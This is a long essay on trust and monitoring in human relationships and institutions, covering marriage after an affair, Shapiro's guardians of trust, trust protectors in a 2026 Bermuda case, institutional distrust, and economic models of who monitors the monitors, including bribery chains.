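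Skilful trusters therefore have to assess risk, but they can't guard against everything and still trust. Carter argues that people who cooperate follow rules that keep their cooperation going, and that a truster can ignore a risk only if following those rules would do nothing about it. Some of these risks are far-fetched. A freak computer fault might make your doctor prescribe the wrong medicine, and nothing in the ordinary dealings between patients and doctors would prevent it. Other risks could be reduced, but only by precautions that would damage or end the cooperation. Monitoring conflicts with trust when it is used to remove either kind of risk. A patient who independently verified every prescription would undermine the relationship that makes a doctor useful to him.

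Carter's account would seem to allow a householder to inspect the trench before the builder pours the concrete, since clients and builders can work together well on those terms. It might even imply that he would be careless not to. If he also slept in a tent beside the trench in case the builder came back at night to remove the steel, he would be guarding against a remote risk, and few builders would go on working for him.

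Carter's account depends on knowing which precautions keep a particular relationship going, and those precautions change over time. Reading a partner's messages would harm many happy marriages. It may be one of the rules that let Sam and Alice stay together in the first months after the affair, but it may drive them apart two years later. If so, Carter's account explains the therapists' time limit better than Gordon's appeal to intentions does, because Alice could intend to restore trust the whole time.

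### Building trust by leaving someone unwatched

Alice watches Sam so that she can come to trust him. In therapeutic trust, by contrast, people hold back from watching someone so that he will become more trustworthy, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house. In Carter's example, you are going away for the weekend and could ask a reliable friend to mind the house and feed the pets. Instead, you ask your sixteen-year-old nephew, who has almost no record of responsibility, because you hope it will do him good.

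The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi denies that this is full trust, since you don't believe your nephew will do what you asked. She points out that people can fairly complain when others entrust things to them without believing in them, and the nephew might say, "But you don't really trust me." Carter answers that the nephew could just as reasonably thank you for trusting him despite your doubts. On Carter's account, this sort of trust has its own aim, which is to build trust *through* the other person doing what you asked. It fails if your nephew holds a party and someone steals the silver. It also fails if he looks after the house perfectly and the two of you are no closer, or if you become closer only because he spent the weekend reading false stories about sacrifices you had made for him.

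The size of the task matters too. A junior employee given an enormous responsibility by a chief executive will probably fail, while looking after a small cactus for a weekend is too minor a task to make anyone more responsible. The other person must also be open to building trust. Carter imagines asking a troubled teenager, Diane, to babysit in the hope of winning her trust. If a recent trauma has closed her off from everyone, or if she holds a grudge against you and only needs the money, she may look after the children well without coming to trust you.

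Ólafsson argues that therapeutic trust can properly increase the truster's confidence only if the truster, having left someone unwatched, finds out afterwards how it went. Ólafsson calls this confirmation monitoring. In Ólafsson's example, you give someone forty dollars to pass on to a charity and have no way of learning whether the money arrived. You might give him more next time, but you would have no better reason to trust him than you had at the start. If the charity phones to confirm each donation, every call gives you a reason to trust him a little more. Parents get the same kind of evidence when they come home and see whether the house is tidy.

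One might object that being trusted can make a person more trustworthy even if nobody checks. Ólafsson replies that this may not happen, and that the truster usually cannot tell whether it has. Someone who thinks forty dollars is not worth the guilt of stealing might decide that fifty is, so trusting him with more would only make him less reliable. In practice, then, therapeutic trust and the monitoring that follows an affair differ mainly in when the truster checks. The parents check once, at the end, because checking during the weekend would take away the responsibility they wanted to give. Alice has to check much earlier, because she has already learned what can happen when she doesn't.

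### Institutions that have abused their power

In *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair*, Gordon (2026) extends her argument from couples to institutions, defending monitoring as a way to repair trust after an institution has abused its power. She argues that trusting an institution differs from trusting a person, particularly in how monitoring reduces the risks people take, and that these differences make certain kinds of monitoring especially promising for institutions. She also judges particular strategies better than the alternatives.

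The philosophers Sareh Pouryousefi and Jonathan Tallant also argue that trust in institutional groups deserves philosophical attention apart from trust in their individual members, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of their research. Institutions differ from individuals in several ways that would favour monitoring. A hospital whose managers hid a series of avoidable deaths can be inspected indefinitely, whereas checks after an affair have to end because a couple can't live well with one partner permanently watching the other. The hospital's staff may resent the inspectors, but the hospital itself has no feelings to hurt, and patients don't want the kind of intimacy with it that surveillance would spoil.

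The work of watching also falls on different people. Alice has to read the messages herself, and the therapists worry that she will become obsessed with them. Patients can leave the hospital's files to inspectors, who didn't suffer the original wrong and do this as a job. Patients also have fewer alternatives to monitoring. Alice can judge Sam's remorse in person, but a patient can't do this with a hospital, whose managers may have left by the time anyone apologises. People also value discretion less in managers who have just used it to hide deaths than they do in a partner.

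Monitoring can only be part of the repair. Gillespie and Daly, in *Repairing Trust in Public Sector Agencies*, group the ways of restoring trust in public bodies into five practices: initial response, investigation, making amends, organisational reform and transparency. Inspectors can help with investigation and transparency. They can establish that the hospital now records its deaths honestly, but they can't make amends to the families on its behalf.

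It is also unclear whether permanent monitoring restores trust in the people being monitored. When Alice stops checking, she and Sam can find out whether she trusts him again. If the inspectors never leave, patients may come back only because they rely on the inspections, without trusting the managers any more than before. That may be enough for someone who needs an operation, but patients cannot read the files themselves, so they have to take the inspectors' word for what is in them.

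## The view that monitors are themselves trusted

Several writers think that whenever someone brings in a monitor, trust moves from one party to another and the need for it never quite goes away. For example, a patient who goes back to a hospital because inspectors now read its files depends less on the managers than he used to, but he now also depends on the inspectors, whom he cannot check either.

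Baier's overseer with the whip is an example. Even a landowner who relies on force has to trust the overseer to stay awake, refuse the labourers' bribes and not steal the grain himself. Baier finds much the same problem in Plato's *Republic*, where the philosopher kings rule everyone but have to trust their underlings not to poison their wine or burn down their libraries.

The landowner may still benefit from hiring an overseer. Instead of worrying about fifty labourers, he can worry about one man, whom he chose himself and sees every evening. But if he hires a second overseer to watch the first, he has to worry about the second.

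### Trust between strangers

The sociologist Susan Shapiro developed this idea for a modern economy in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). She defines trust as giving someone else resources, authority or responsibility to act on your behalf, for an uncertain future return to you, whatever your state of mind. A saver therefore trusts his pension fund even if he worries about it, whereas Baier would say that he merely relies on it.

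Shapiro was responding to another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, who had argued in 1985 that trust in business comes mainly from personal connections. Firms buy from suppliers they have dealt with before, and their managers know each other. Shapiro agrees that people prefer to rely on such connections when they can. But the features that make an agent useful often also make the agent a stranger. A saver joins a money market fund because it pools the money of thousands of people, and for the same reason he will never know the people who run it. The friendly broker who sells him the fund represents a huge company, and their friendship gives the saver little control over what the company does.

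A contract is the other obvious protection, but Shapiro gives several reasons why it falls short. Nobody has time to negotiate with the plant that treats their water, the company that makes their cereal and the reporters who bring them the evening news. One agent may also serve many people who want different things, such as safe investments and profitable ones. The truster may also know too little to write the instructions, like Baier with her drains. A driver can ask the mechanic to hand back the parts he replaced, but she can't tell whether they were worn out. Even a clear contract is little use to people who can't see whether the agent kept it, as the dead can't check on their executors.

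Impersonal trust comes in degrees, and Shapiro lists six circumstances in which it can arise:

- The two sides have no social ties.
- They deal with each other only occasionally.
- The agent does this sort of business all the time, and the truster does it once.
- The truster cannot judge the work, because he can't see it, can't understand it or has to wait years for the result.
- The agent already holds the truster's property, so he can't simply walk away.
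- Nobody can easily undo what the agent does, as with surgery.

The pension saver meets nearly all of these conditions, but a householder hiring a builder meets only some. He will probably commission one extension in his life, while she builds several a year, and he can't judge the foundations she lays. But he can talk to her every morning and ask her last client what she was like.

### The guardians of trust

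When trusters cannot control their agents, other people and arrangements are meant to control them as the trusters would if they could. Shapiro calls these the guardians of trust.

Procedural norms imitate a contract, but they cover how agents do the job, because nobody can tell a surgeon or a company director exactly what result to produce. Agents must put the client's interests before their own, disclose what they know honestly, and follow the basic procedures of their trade. Shapiro sets the last requirement low enough that an agent can meet it and still botch a repair or miss a fraud. Her example of failing it is a board that agreed to sell its company for $688 million after one two-hour meeting, apparently without any research. The Delaware Supreme Court held the directors liable. Organisations support such norms by dividing up work so that a thief needs an accomplice, and by moving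 staff around so that accomplices don't stay together for long.

Selection replaces knowing someone personally. Shapiro borrows from Max Weber, who described how the followers of a charismatic leader find a successor. They may choose from the leader's family, accept his own nominee, let a qualified staff choose, or train someone. The modern equivalents are class barriers, references from people already in the profession, licensing agencies, and professional schools. Weber also described American Protestant sects that investigated a candidate's moral worth before baptising him. His certificate of membership then got him credit from strangers in other towns.

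Other guardians watch agents who are already at work. Magazines employ fact checkers, and kosher butchers pay inspectors to certify their meat. Composers can't listen to every radio station, jukebox and skating rink for their own songs, so they assign their royalties to a society that listens on their behalf.

Insurance compensates the truster when other safeguards fail. A court-appointed conservator who manages an incapable person's money buys a bond worth as much as the estate, and doctors carry malpractice insurance. Some critics think that generous coverage makes people careless. Others reply that insurers also act as monitors, since they inspect premises, audit books and set standards.

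### Guardians who need guarding

A guardian also acts for people who cannot check his work. He usually knows more than they do, works where they can't see him and needs some discretion. An inspector can take a bribe, and an insurer can run out of money before a claim arrives.

Shapiro's best example is a fraud in which swindlers selling shares in an obscure company tell investors that "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." protects their money. The insurer's logo closely resembles that of the American agency that insures bank deposits, but it has no assets, and the swindlers or their associates often run it. Shapiro finds it curious that such schemes fool even very cautious people. Their caution may be why the schemes work, since careful investors ask who guarantees their money and the swindlers can name an insurer.

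Shapiro answers the old question of who guards the guardians with "Trust does." People expect guardians, like the agents they oversee, to be disinterested, honest and competent. When people begin to fear that the guardians will fall short too, they appoint someone to oversee the guardians. After each failure they extend trust to one more party, which Shapiro compares to throwing good money after bad.

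The extra layers also make agents less useful, because they restrict good agents along with bad ones. Moving staff around breaks up conspiracies but makes it harder for staff to build experience in one job. The sociologist Donald Cressey told a conference of accountants that controls strict enough to prevent all embezzlement would leave very little business to do. Shapiro also quotes journalists who complain that their rules of objectivity sometimes oblige them to print a politician's lie without contradicting it.

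Shapiro admits that she generalizes broadly. Her evidence is a large collection of cases, many from newspapers of the time, and it cannot show that people with more guardians end up worse off. She asks why agents so rarely cheat when they have the chance. She also grants that overlapping guardians can act as a safety net, though in other cases one failure leads to others. If a bad foundation goes unnoticed only when both the builder and the surveyor fail, the householder is usually safer for having hired the surveyor. He has to trust more people, but each of them can do less harm alone. Her argument shows that monitors need to be trusted, but not that adding them is self-defeating. Economists have tried to end the chain of monitors with incentives instead.

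Granovetter had already raised a more basic objection, that institutional controls "do not produce trust but instead are a functional substitute for it". A shopkeeper who has someone count the till every night, and sacks any cashier whose till is short, gives her cashiers a reason not to steal, but she doesn't trust them any more than she did before.

Shapiro replies that only measures which nearly eliminate the agent, or the uncertainty, can replace trust. The shopkeeper could eliminate the agent by working the till herself. Everything else, including threats, inspections and compensation, is meant to make people willing to entrust things to each other. Shapiro doesn't think personal ties are very different. A cousin who borrows money knows that he will have to face the family at Christmas, which also controls him.

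The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. In Baier's sense of the word, Granovetter is right about the cashiers, because the shopkeeper relies on their fear of losing their jobs. But his objection doesn't apply to the person who counts the till. The shopkeeper depends on that person to count honestly, and if she relies on fear there too, somebody has to be able to catch a false count. Shapiro's main point therefore holds even if we call this dependence rather than trust.

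### What a monitor must be trusted to do

The householder trusts his surveyor to pay attention. A builder whose mind wanders may lay uneven courses of brick and may notice them, but a surveyor who isn't paying attention still reports no defects, exactly as he would if he had looked hard at good work. Most visits to a good builder turn up nothing, so the surveyor has to keep looking closely at work that is nearly always fine.

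The surveyor also has to be independent of the builder. It does no harm if the builder is fond of the householder and wants to please him, but it may do a good deal of harm if the surveyor is fond of the builder or hopes her firm will recommend him to its next client. Some distance from the householder helps too, since a householder who badly wants to move in by Christmas may let the surveyor know which findings he wants. Independence depends on circumstances as much as character, which is why organisations make officials sell their shares or put them in blind trusts, and why Plato went further and forbade his guardians to have families.

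The surveyor also has to report truthfully. A builder can lie about where she was on Friday and still build a sound wall. But if the surveyor has no power to stop the work, the householder gets only his report, and a false report is worse than none. Truthfulness includes saying what he didn't see, for instance because the builder had covered the drains before he arrived. As Shapiro points out, an auditor who reports bad news about a company may lose its business.

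Finally, the surveyor must be ready to object. Stopping a concrete pour costs the householder money, annoys everyone on the site and makes the surveyor look foolish if he is wrong. A timid surveyor may see the fault but let the lorry empty its load while he waits for the right moment to speak. But one who objects to everything is only protecting himself from blame, and the householder soon learns to ignore him and is left without a monitor.

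A person can easily suit one role and not the other. The kind, obliging person whom Hawley describes, who cannot say no, might build a good wall if she took on one job at a time, but she would be a hopeless surveyor. A man who finds fault with every wall might be a good surveyor, but he would never finish building a wall himself. Even if he knows nothing about concrete, the householder's brother may be the best person to report that the builder goes home at noon.

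### Trustee, protector and court

The law of trusts divides these jobs among different people. A settlor gives property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it for the beneficiaries. Suppose a grandmother puts her shares into a trust for two grandchildren and makes a bank the trustee. The law professor Robert Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, points out that the bank may neglect the grandchildren or ignore what their grandmother wanted.

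Traditionally only the beneficiaries could sue the trustee. They are often poor monitors, because they may be infants or not yet born, and each may leave the trouble of suing to the others. They may also want something the trust forbids. If two adult grandchildren paid the bank to hand over the whole fund at once, against their grandmother's terms, nobody with a right to sue would complain. She could keep that right herself only by keeping an interest in the trust, which would probably bring a tax bill, and she could not use it after her death.

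Many settlors therefore appoint a protector, often an unpaid friend, who may have the power to replace the trustee or approve changes to the trust. Sitkoff explains that a friend who is loyal and knows the family well should still not be the trustee if he doesn't know how to manage investments. He doesn't need to know this as protector, because the bank manages the money and he judges whether it is acting as the grandmother would have wanted.

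Sitkoff admits that the protector may also neglect the grandmother's wishes or her grandchildren, but he expects the gain in supervision to outweigh this. That is plausible, though he offers no measurements. He suggests letting each protector choose the next, so that the post stays with people connected to her. But her friend's friend's friend will know very little about her, and in a trust that lasts for centuries, the protector and the trustee will eventually both be strangers to her.

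A dispute over a group of family trusts, mostly run from Bermuda and worth billions of pounds, was about how much a settlor should leave to the protector's judgment. The trustees wanted to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two thirds to one third. Under the trust deeds, they needed the protectors' written consent to pay out capital. The protectors were inclined to refuse because they thought the plan unfair and worried that it might reduce the value of the family's shares in a company. The deeds didn't say how the protectors should decide. One branch argued that they could only check whether reasonable, properly informed trustees could have made such a decision, while the other argued that they could refuse simply because they thought the decision was bad.

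Two Bermuda courts chose the narrower role. The Court of Appeal thought a protector was normally a watchdog, and that one with its own discretion would in effect make the final decision. The Privy Council, Bermuda's highest court of appeal, reversed this in March 2026. Lords Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, noted that the deeds let the protectors give up their powers whenever they liked, even permanently, which would be strange for a watchdog. If joint protectors disagreed, the deeds let the trustees go ahead after hearing both sides, even if one protector had just called the plan unlawful. A settlor who wanted a legal check would probably have chosen trust lawyers and asked them to check more than the largest decisions.

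Briggs and Richards also relied on a 2021 Jersey judgment by Sir Michael Birt. He argued that a settlor who appoints a trusted friend wants the friend's judgment, since a court can already check whether a decision is rational. Trustees might, for example, pay a large sum to a young grandchild who asks for it. No court would call this irrational, but the settlor may have hoped the friend would prevent it. The argument fits the Bermuda case imperfectly, because the protectors there were paid companies, not family friends. The wording of the deeds is better evidence for the result.

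The decision bears on whether monitors need trust. A protector who only checked lawfulness would need relatively little trust, because a judge could check the same thing afterwards, but he would also add little for the same reason. A protector who judges the merits adds something that a court will not, and to do so he needs the discretion that Baier associates with trust. A monitor who contributes more of his own judgment is also harder for others to check.

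Protectors like these still owe duties of loyalty, so they cannot profit from the role or act where their interests conflict with it. They also cannot use a veto over one matter to get their way on another. Birt added that a protector must not hold out for the plan he would have chosen as trustee, and should often consent to one he thinks second best. Deadlock remains possible, and Briggs and Richards accept this as a deliberate part of the design, although both sides have a duty to look for common ground.

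A protector's loyalty to the settlor can become a problem. In a 2012 Jersey case, beneficiaries asked the court to remove a protector who saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". The court blamed this belief for the complete breakdown of their relationship and said his main duty was to the beneficiaries. Sitkoff wants the protector to decide as the settlor would have, but on the court's view a friend who did only that would be failing at the job.

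Beneficiaries also have a right to information, so they can do some of the monitoring themselves. Briggs and Richards describe a 2013 Bermuda case in which a beneficiary asked for the trust's accounts. The deed barred the trustee from releasing them without the consent of the protector, who was also the principal beneficiary, and he refused. Under the deed, he also owed no duty of loyalty to anyone, but the court held that he still had to use his power in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries, who need information to enforce the trust. Without that ruling, the monitor could have withheld information from the people he was supposed to protect.

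The parties still have to trust the judges. In the 2026 case the Privy Council corrected two lower courts, but no higher court could review its decision. It heard the case in private to protect the children in the family and some market-sensitive information, but it published its reasons, so other lawyers can at least read them and say where they think the judges went wrong.

### Distrust built into offices

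In the eighteenth century, David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose that every man is a knave who seeks only his private interest. He knew that most people aren't, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation was that people behave worse in public life than in private, because they will go to great lengths for their party, which will applaud them for it.

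A designer who follows Hume's advice gives officials fixed terms, divides their powers and sends in auditors. Citizens might then have better reason to trust officials they have never met. The criminologist John Braithwaite argues that distrust built deeply enough into institutions lets trust flourish in everyday life. If the council routinely audits every planning decision, a resident can deal with the clerk without wondering whether she takes bribes. The clerk has no reason to feel insulted by the audits, since the council would audit anyone in her job.

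The maxim also doesn't require thinking badly of any particular official. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), a study of Jeremy Bentham's political theory, presents trust and distrust as going together and treats institutional design as a distinct standpoint. Someone drafting the rules for a treasurer's office can trust the present treasurer completely and still plan for a thief, because she doesn't know who will hold the post in thirty years.

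How often people use the controls matters too. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) expects democracy to do most for trust when institutional distrust stays in the background as a kind of insurance, used sparingly and after serious breaches. This suits courts and impeachment better than audits, because an auditor who visits only after a scandal won't find thefts that nobody has noticed.

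The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only when nobody has unchecked power over them. His *Republican Theory and Political Trust* (1998) applies that tradition to trust in government. Pettit favours strong checks on officials, but he worries that institutions designed for knaves will produce knaves. Many officials do their work properly because they think it is right and value the good opinion of others. If the rules treat them all as likely thieves, they may start asking what they can get away with. They also lose the chance to earn anyone's good opinion, since people will attribute their honesty to the penalties.

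Pettit would have a city first try to choose people who are already inclined to do the job well, then use rewards and penalties that don't crowd out their better reasons, and reserve severe penalties for the few real knaves. This approach keeps the severe penalties of Hume's maxim and differs from it mainly in the order of the steps. It also demands more of the guardians, who have to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one before deciding how severely to respond.

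### Officeholders who answer to one another

More recently, Ceva, Bocchiola and Martino (2026) argue in *Endogenous institutional trustworthiness* that the debate about declining trust in institutions focuses too much on citizens and misses a kind of failure inside the institutions. In their view, officeholders have good reason to trust one another to keep the institution working only if they hold each other to account for how they use their powers and share responsibility for what the institution does. They argue that this goes beyond ordinary professional ethics. An official could follow her profession's code exactly and still treat her colleagues' conduct as none of her business.

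In a council's building department, one inspector might approve the foundations of a house, and a second might approve the finished house partly on the strength of the first approval. If the second inspector finds out that the first has been signing forms without visiting the sites, she may well feel betrayed, because he has made her own approvals worthless. Bocchiola and colleagues (2022), in workshop slides on the same project, treat blame and betrayal between colleagues as a way of diagnosing what has gone wrong in an institution, and as a reason for its members to rebuild their trust in each other.

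Under this proposal, every officeholder is both agent and monitor. This answers part of Pettit's worry, because a colleague who asks you to explain a decision is treating you as someone with reasons to give. It also means that the monitors know the work. Shapiro reports that defenders of self-regulation have long made a similar argument, that inspectors inside a firm are there every day, understand its particular risks, and hear things nobody would tell an outsider.

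Shapiro also reports the common complaint that professions which police themselves catch the weak and marginal offenders but overlook bad habits that everyone shares. If all the inspectors sign forms without visiting, they can sincerely hold each other to account and find nothing wrong. Ceva could answer that officials have to justify what they do by the purpose of their office, not by local custom. These inspectors do fail her test, but someone still has to notice the failure.

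In *The Open Texture of Public Institutional Action and Its Corruption*, a reply to critics of their book on political corruption, Ceva and Ferretti accept that courts and anticorruption authorities can help, but only as "props" for what officeholders do themselves. They also count citizenship as an office, with powers such as the vote, so the citizens who hold a parliament to account are not really outsiders. This means more people may demand an explanation, but it doesn't give them an inspector's access or knowledge. A resident whose new extension has started to crack can ask the council why it approved the foundations, but if nobody inspected them, she may not find out unless one of the inspectors admits it.

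## The view that incentives can take the place of a trusted monitor

The Roman satirist Juvenal mocked husbands who set guards over their wives. A clever wife would begin her affairs with the guards, he thought, so who would guard them? Economists have taken this problem seriously. If a monitor is as selfish as the person he watches, he seems to need a monitor of his own, who needs another, and so on without end. This is the regress of monitors. Shapiro thought that any such chain ends in trust. Many economists have instead looked for pay and penalties that would make even a selfish monitor watch carefully and report truthfully.

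In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) compared Juvenal with Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the city's guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz thought that anyone who reads a newspaper can see that Glaucon was wrong. But he didn't side with Juvenal either. Societies enforce many of their rules tolerably well without an endless supply of guards, so something must stop the regress of guards guarding guards.

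Economists sometimes find a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own actions, and conclude too quickly that the rules will enforce themselves. Hurwicz objected that this considers only the moves the rules allow. A chess player with no better legal move can still do better by shifting a piece while her opponent is out of the room. Similarly, an honest report may be the best one a monitor is allowed to give, but the scheme can still fail if someone offers him a bribe.

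### Paying the monitor with what is left over

Two removal men carry a piano upstairs. The customer can see that the piano has arrived but not how much each man lifted, so each is tempted to leave the weight to the other. A foreman could watch them and pay each man for what he lifts, but somebody has to make sure the foreman watches. In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed making the monitor the owner. The owner pays the men's wages and keeps whatever remains. If he stops watching, the men slack off, the firm moves fewer pianos and he loses money, so nobody else needs to watch him.

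Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, pointed out that this owner decides whether the men have earned wages that he himself must pay. Once the piano is upstairs, he gains by claiming that they slacked off. If he will claim this whatever they do, he has no reason to watch them, and if they expect the claim, they have no reason to lift. Rahman grants that the argument is weaker when the same people will work together again. Men whom the owner has cheated may refuse to carry his next piano.

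The economist Bengt Holmström thought that an owner might not need to watch the team. If everyone can see how good the result is, the owner can pay the whole team when it is good and nobody when it is bad, which gives each member a reason to work. This works only when the result is visible. A householder whose foundations are under concrete can't see whether they are good, so he can't tell whether to pay the team.

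Another possibility is to separate the person who watches from the person who pays. Roland Strausz's *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997) compares an employer who watches a worker himself with one who hires a supervisor who is no better at watching. Hiring the supervisor benefits the employer because he can adjust everyone's incentives more finely and can commit to wages that he couldn't credibly promise if he did the watching. An employer may decide not to check once the work is done, but a supervisor whose own pay depends on checking has a reason to do it. Strausz finds that delegation still benefits the employer when the supervisor and the worker can collude. As Rahman notes, though, Strausz assumes that the supervisor finds hard evidence, which he can't misreport. This limits the result, because many supervisors have no such evidence and can only give their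 word.

### Guards in a circle and guards with a conscience

Hurwicz suggested that a few guards could be enough if they watched each other in a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches him, and a third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so every guard is watched.

Hurwicz didn't work this out formally. He said only that the circle works if watching makes people truthful, which assumes most of what he needed to show. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the guards in a circle have some indirect control over their own monitors, which makes it easier for them to collude. A guard who catches his neighbour pocketing a coin may remember that this neighbour watches his own monitor, and all three might prefer to divide the treasure.

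Elections are a more promising way to stop the regress. If the police and their supervisors are both corrupt, voters can throw out any supervisors who hold elected office. Voters have their own reason to do this, because the police are supposed to protect them. Ambition can have a similar effect without an election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed on a share of that. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt staff arrested. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe they did this to advance their careers and protect themselves from blame.

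Voters usually know very little about what an agency does. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, studied a chain in which an official chooses how hard to work and each overseer chooses whether to make the effort to investigate. An overseer can punish only by dismissing the person directly below. The voters see whether the policy succeeded and who dismissed whom, but not how hard anyone worked. Adding overseers can still make the official work harder. A second overseer can help where one alone does little, because she makes it more credible that the first will judge the official by what he did. Further overseers help only while the top one is unsure enough of the outcome to investigate.

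Overseers can be worse when they are better informed. If they learn whether the policy succeeded before they decide whom to keep, none of them investigates, and each can keep or dismiss people based on the result, which the voters could have done without them. The model also leaves out bribery, so it doesn't show that a chain like the one in Hurwicz's corrupt agency would have worked better with another supervisor at the top.

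Hurwicz also believed that some guardians are simply honest. He called them intervenors, people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or public respect to discourage it in others. He had certain judges in mind, and said that such people may be rare but do exist. In his terms, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors, and Juvenal that none were. A society that chooses its judges well can end the regress with an intervenor, but an intervenor is the kind of trusted monitor that incentives were meant to replace. Hurwicz argued against Juvenal that elections and ambition can sometimes end the regress without one.

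### Asking a question whose answer you know

Rahman begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays it for reporting a match, he will always report that instead. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

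In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to find out which report will earn him his wage.

He illustrates the idea with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday the equivalent of $1 in effort, and looking costs Robinson the same. If Robinson looks, he learns for certain whether Friday worked; otherwise he learns nothing. Their employer, who can see neither of them, usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. When she asks Robinson to look, she pays him only if his report matches what she told Friday.

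Let μ be the probability that she tells Friday to work. Rahman sets Robinson's payment at 1/μ dollars for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) dollars for correctly reporting shirking. If she tells Friday to work nine times in ten, these come to about $1.11 and $10. The rarer answer has to pay more, or Robinson could do well by giving the common one every time. With these payments, either answer is worth $1 on average to someone who gives it without looking:

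- Always reporting work: 0.9 × $1.11 = $1
- Always reporting shirking: 0.1 × $10 = $1

If Robinson looks and tells the truth, he earns both amounts, $2 on average. If he rests, he earns only $1, but he also saves the effort, so he again ends up with $2. Rahman's payments are therefore the smallest that will do, and they leave Robinson indifferent. If the employer doubles them, he strictly prefers to look:

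| What Robinson does | Average value to him, Rahman's payments | Average value to him, payments doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Looks and tells the truth | $2 | $4 |
| Rests and always reports work | $2 | $3 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | $2 | $3 |
| Looks and lies | $0 | $0 |

The monitor also has no reason to lie once he has looked. If he sees Friday working, he can infer that the employer told Friday to work, so he will be paid only if he reports that Friday worked.

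The employer pays Friday if she told him to work, she asked Robinson to look, and Robinson reports that Friday worked. Friday doesn't know when Robinson is looking, as in the inspection games that game theorists use to study spot checks. If Robinson looks one time in ten, a $10 payment is worth $1 on average to Friday. That just covers his effort, so a slightly larger payment makes him prefer to work. When the employer tells him to shirk, he earns nothing whether or not he works, so he is happy to rest.

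The employer can't have Friday work all the time, because Robinson would then know the right answer without looking. He would stop looking, and then Friday would stop working. She can make the shirking and the looking as rare as she likes, but the rarer they are, the larger the payments must be. If she tells Friday to shirk one time in a hundred, Robinson must get at least $100 for catching it. Rahman admits that real employers can't pay unlimited amounts. He also suggests a cheaper test, in which Friday does something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks, and the employer sees whether Robinson reports it.

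Rahman extends this to larger groups and uses it to end the regress. Suppose Robinson departs from his instructions. If this affects what he reports, the employer can discourage it with a suitable trick question. If it makes no difference to his reports, whatever Friday does, then he is still telling her what Friday did. For example, he might find that he can tell what Friday did from the mud on his spade, and stop walking out to the field. The employer has no reason to object, since she only wanted the information. Robinson may later find an even lazier method that works equally well, but Rahman assumes that he has a finite number of options, so he will eventually run out of lazier ones.

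Many organisations already use tests like this. The US Transportation Security Administration puts images of bombs on its baggage screeners' displays, and retailers send in mystery shoppers. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, a client may include pictures whose quality she already knows in a batch for workers to check. These tests are easy to run because the employer can plant the fault herself and no real harm follows. Similarly, a householder could ask his builder to tie one steel bar wrongly, pay the surveyor only if he finds it, and have the builder fix it before the concrete goes in. But the surveyor might become very good at finding badly tied bars and still miss a soft patch of ground, which the householder wouldn't know how to plant.

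The builder might also tell the surveyor which bar it was. Friday and Robinson can cheat in the same way, because Robinson needn't look if Friday tells him what the employer said. Rahman replies that Robinson needn't believe Friday, and adjusts the payments so that Friday has no reason to tell Robinson the truth. Rahman concedes that this doesn't stop Robinson from buying the information, but says the employer could prevent that too if there were a second worker, called Saturday.

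### Bribes

A monitor who finds a fault can take a bribe to hide it. Jean Tirole began the formal study of this problem in 1986, and he and others have since asked when an employer gains by hiring a supervisor who may side with the worker. As Landa and Le Bihan describe these models, the supervisor only investigates and reports, and the employer decides what to do. A dishonest worker who faces a fine of $100 will pay the supervisor up to $100 to keep quiet, so the employer has to offer at least that much for a report. But a reward of $100 may tempt the supervisor to accuse honest workers.

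Someone therefore has to check the accusations, and Strulovici asks what happens if each new monitor can also take a bribe from the one before. Suppose a council pays an inspector $100 for exposing a bad builder, and false accusers get caught half the time. To stop him inventing accusations, the council must set the fine at $200 or more. A second inspector who catches him could take a bribe of up to $200 to keep quiet, so her reward for reporting him must be at least $200. She might then invent accusations herself, so both her fine and the reward for catching her must be at least $400. The minimum reward doubles with each inspector and reaches $51,200 for the tenth.

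No council can pay rewards that grow without limit. Strulovici proves that if rewards are capped at any level, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully, provided that investigations sometimes fail and neighbouring monitors can always strike a deal when it suits them both. A monitor has no reason to investigate honestly if his successor won't, and the same reasoning applies to each monitor before him, back to the first inspector.

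Strulovici's *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), an extended abstract of the larger project, adds another reason why long chains fail. If the first nine investigators find nothing, the suspect is probably innocent, so the tenth has little to gain from spending time on the case.

Strulovici's result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fix a corrupt inspectorate by adding another layer of inspectors. But it assumes that any two neighbours in the chain of monitoring can make a deal and keep it. In practice, an inspector who takes a bribe has to worry that the other person is secretly recording the conversation. The argument also assumes that people reason back through many levels of monitoring, which a busy building inspector may not do.

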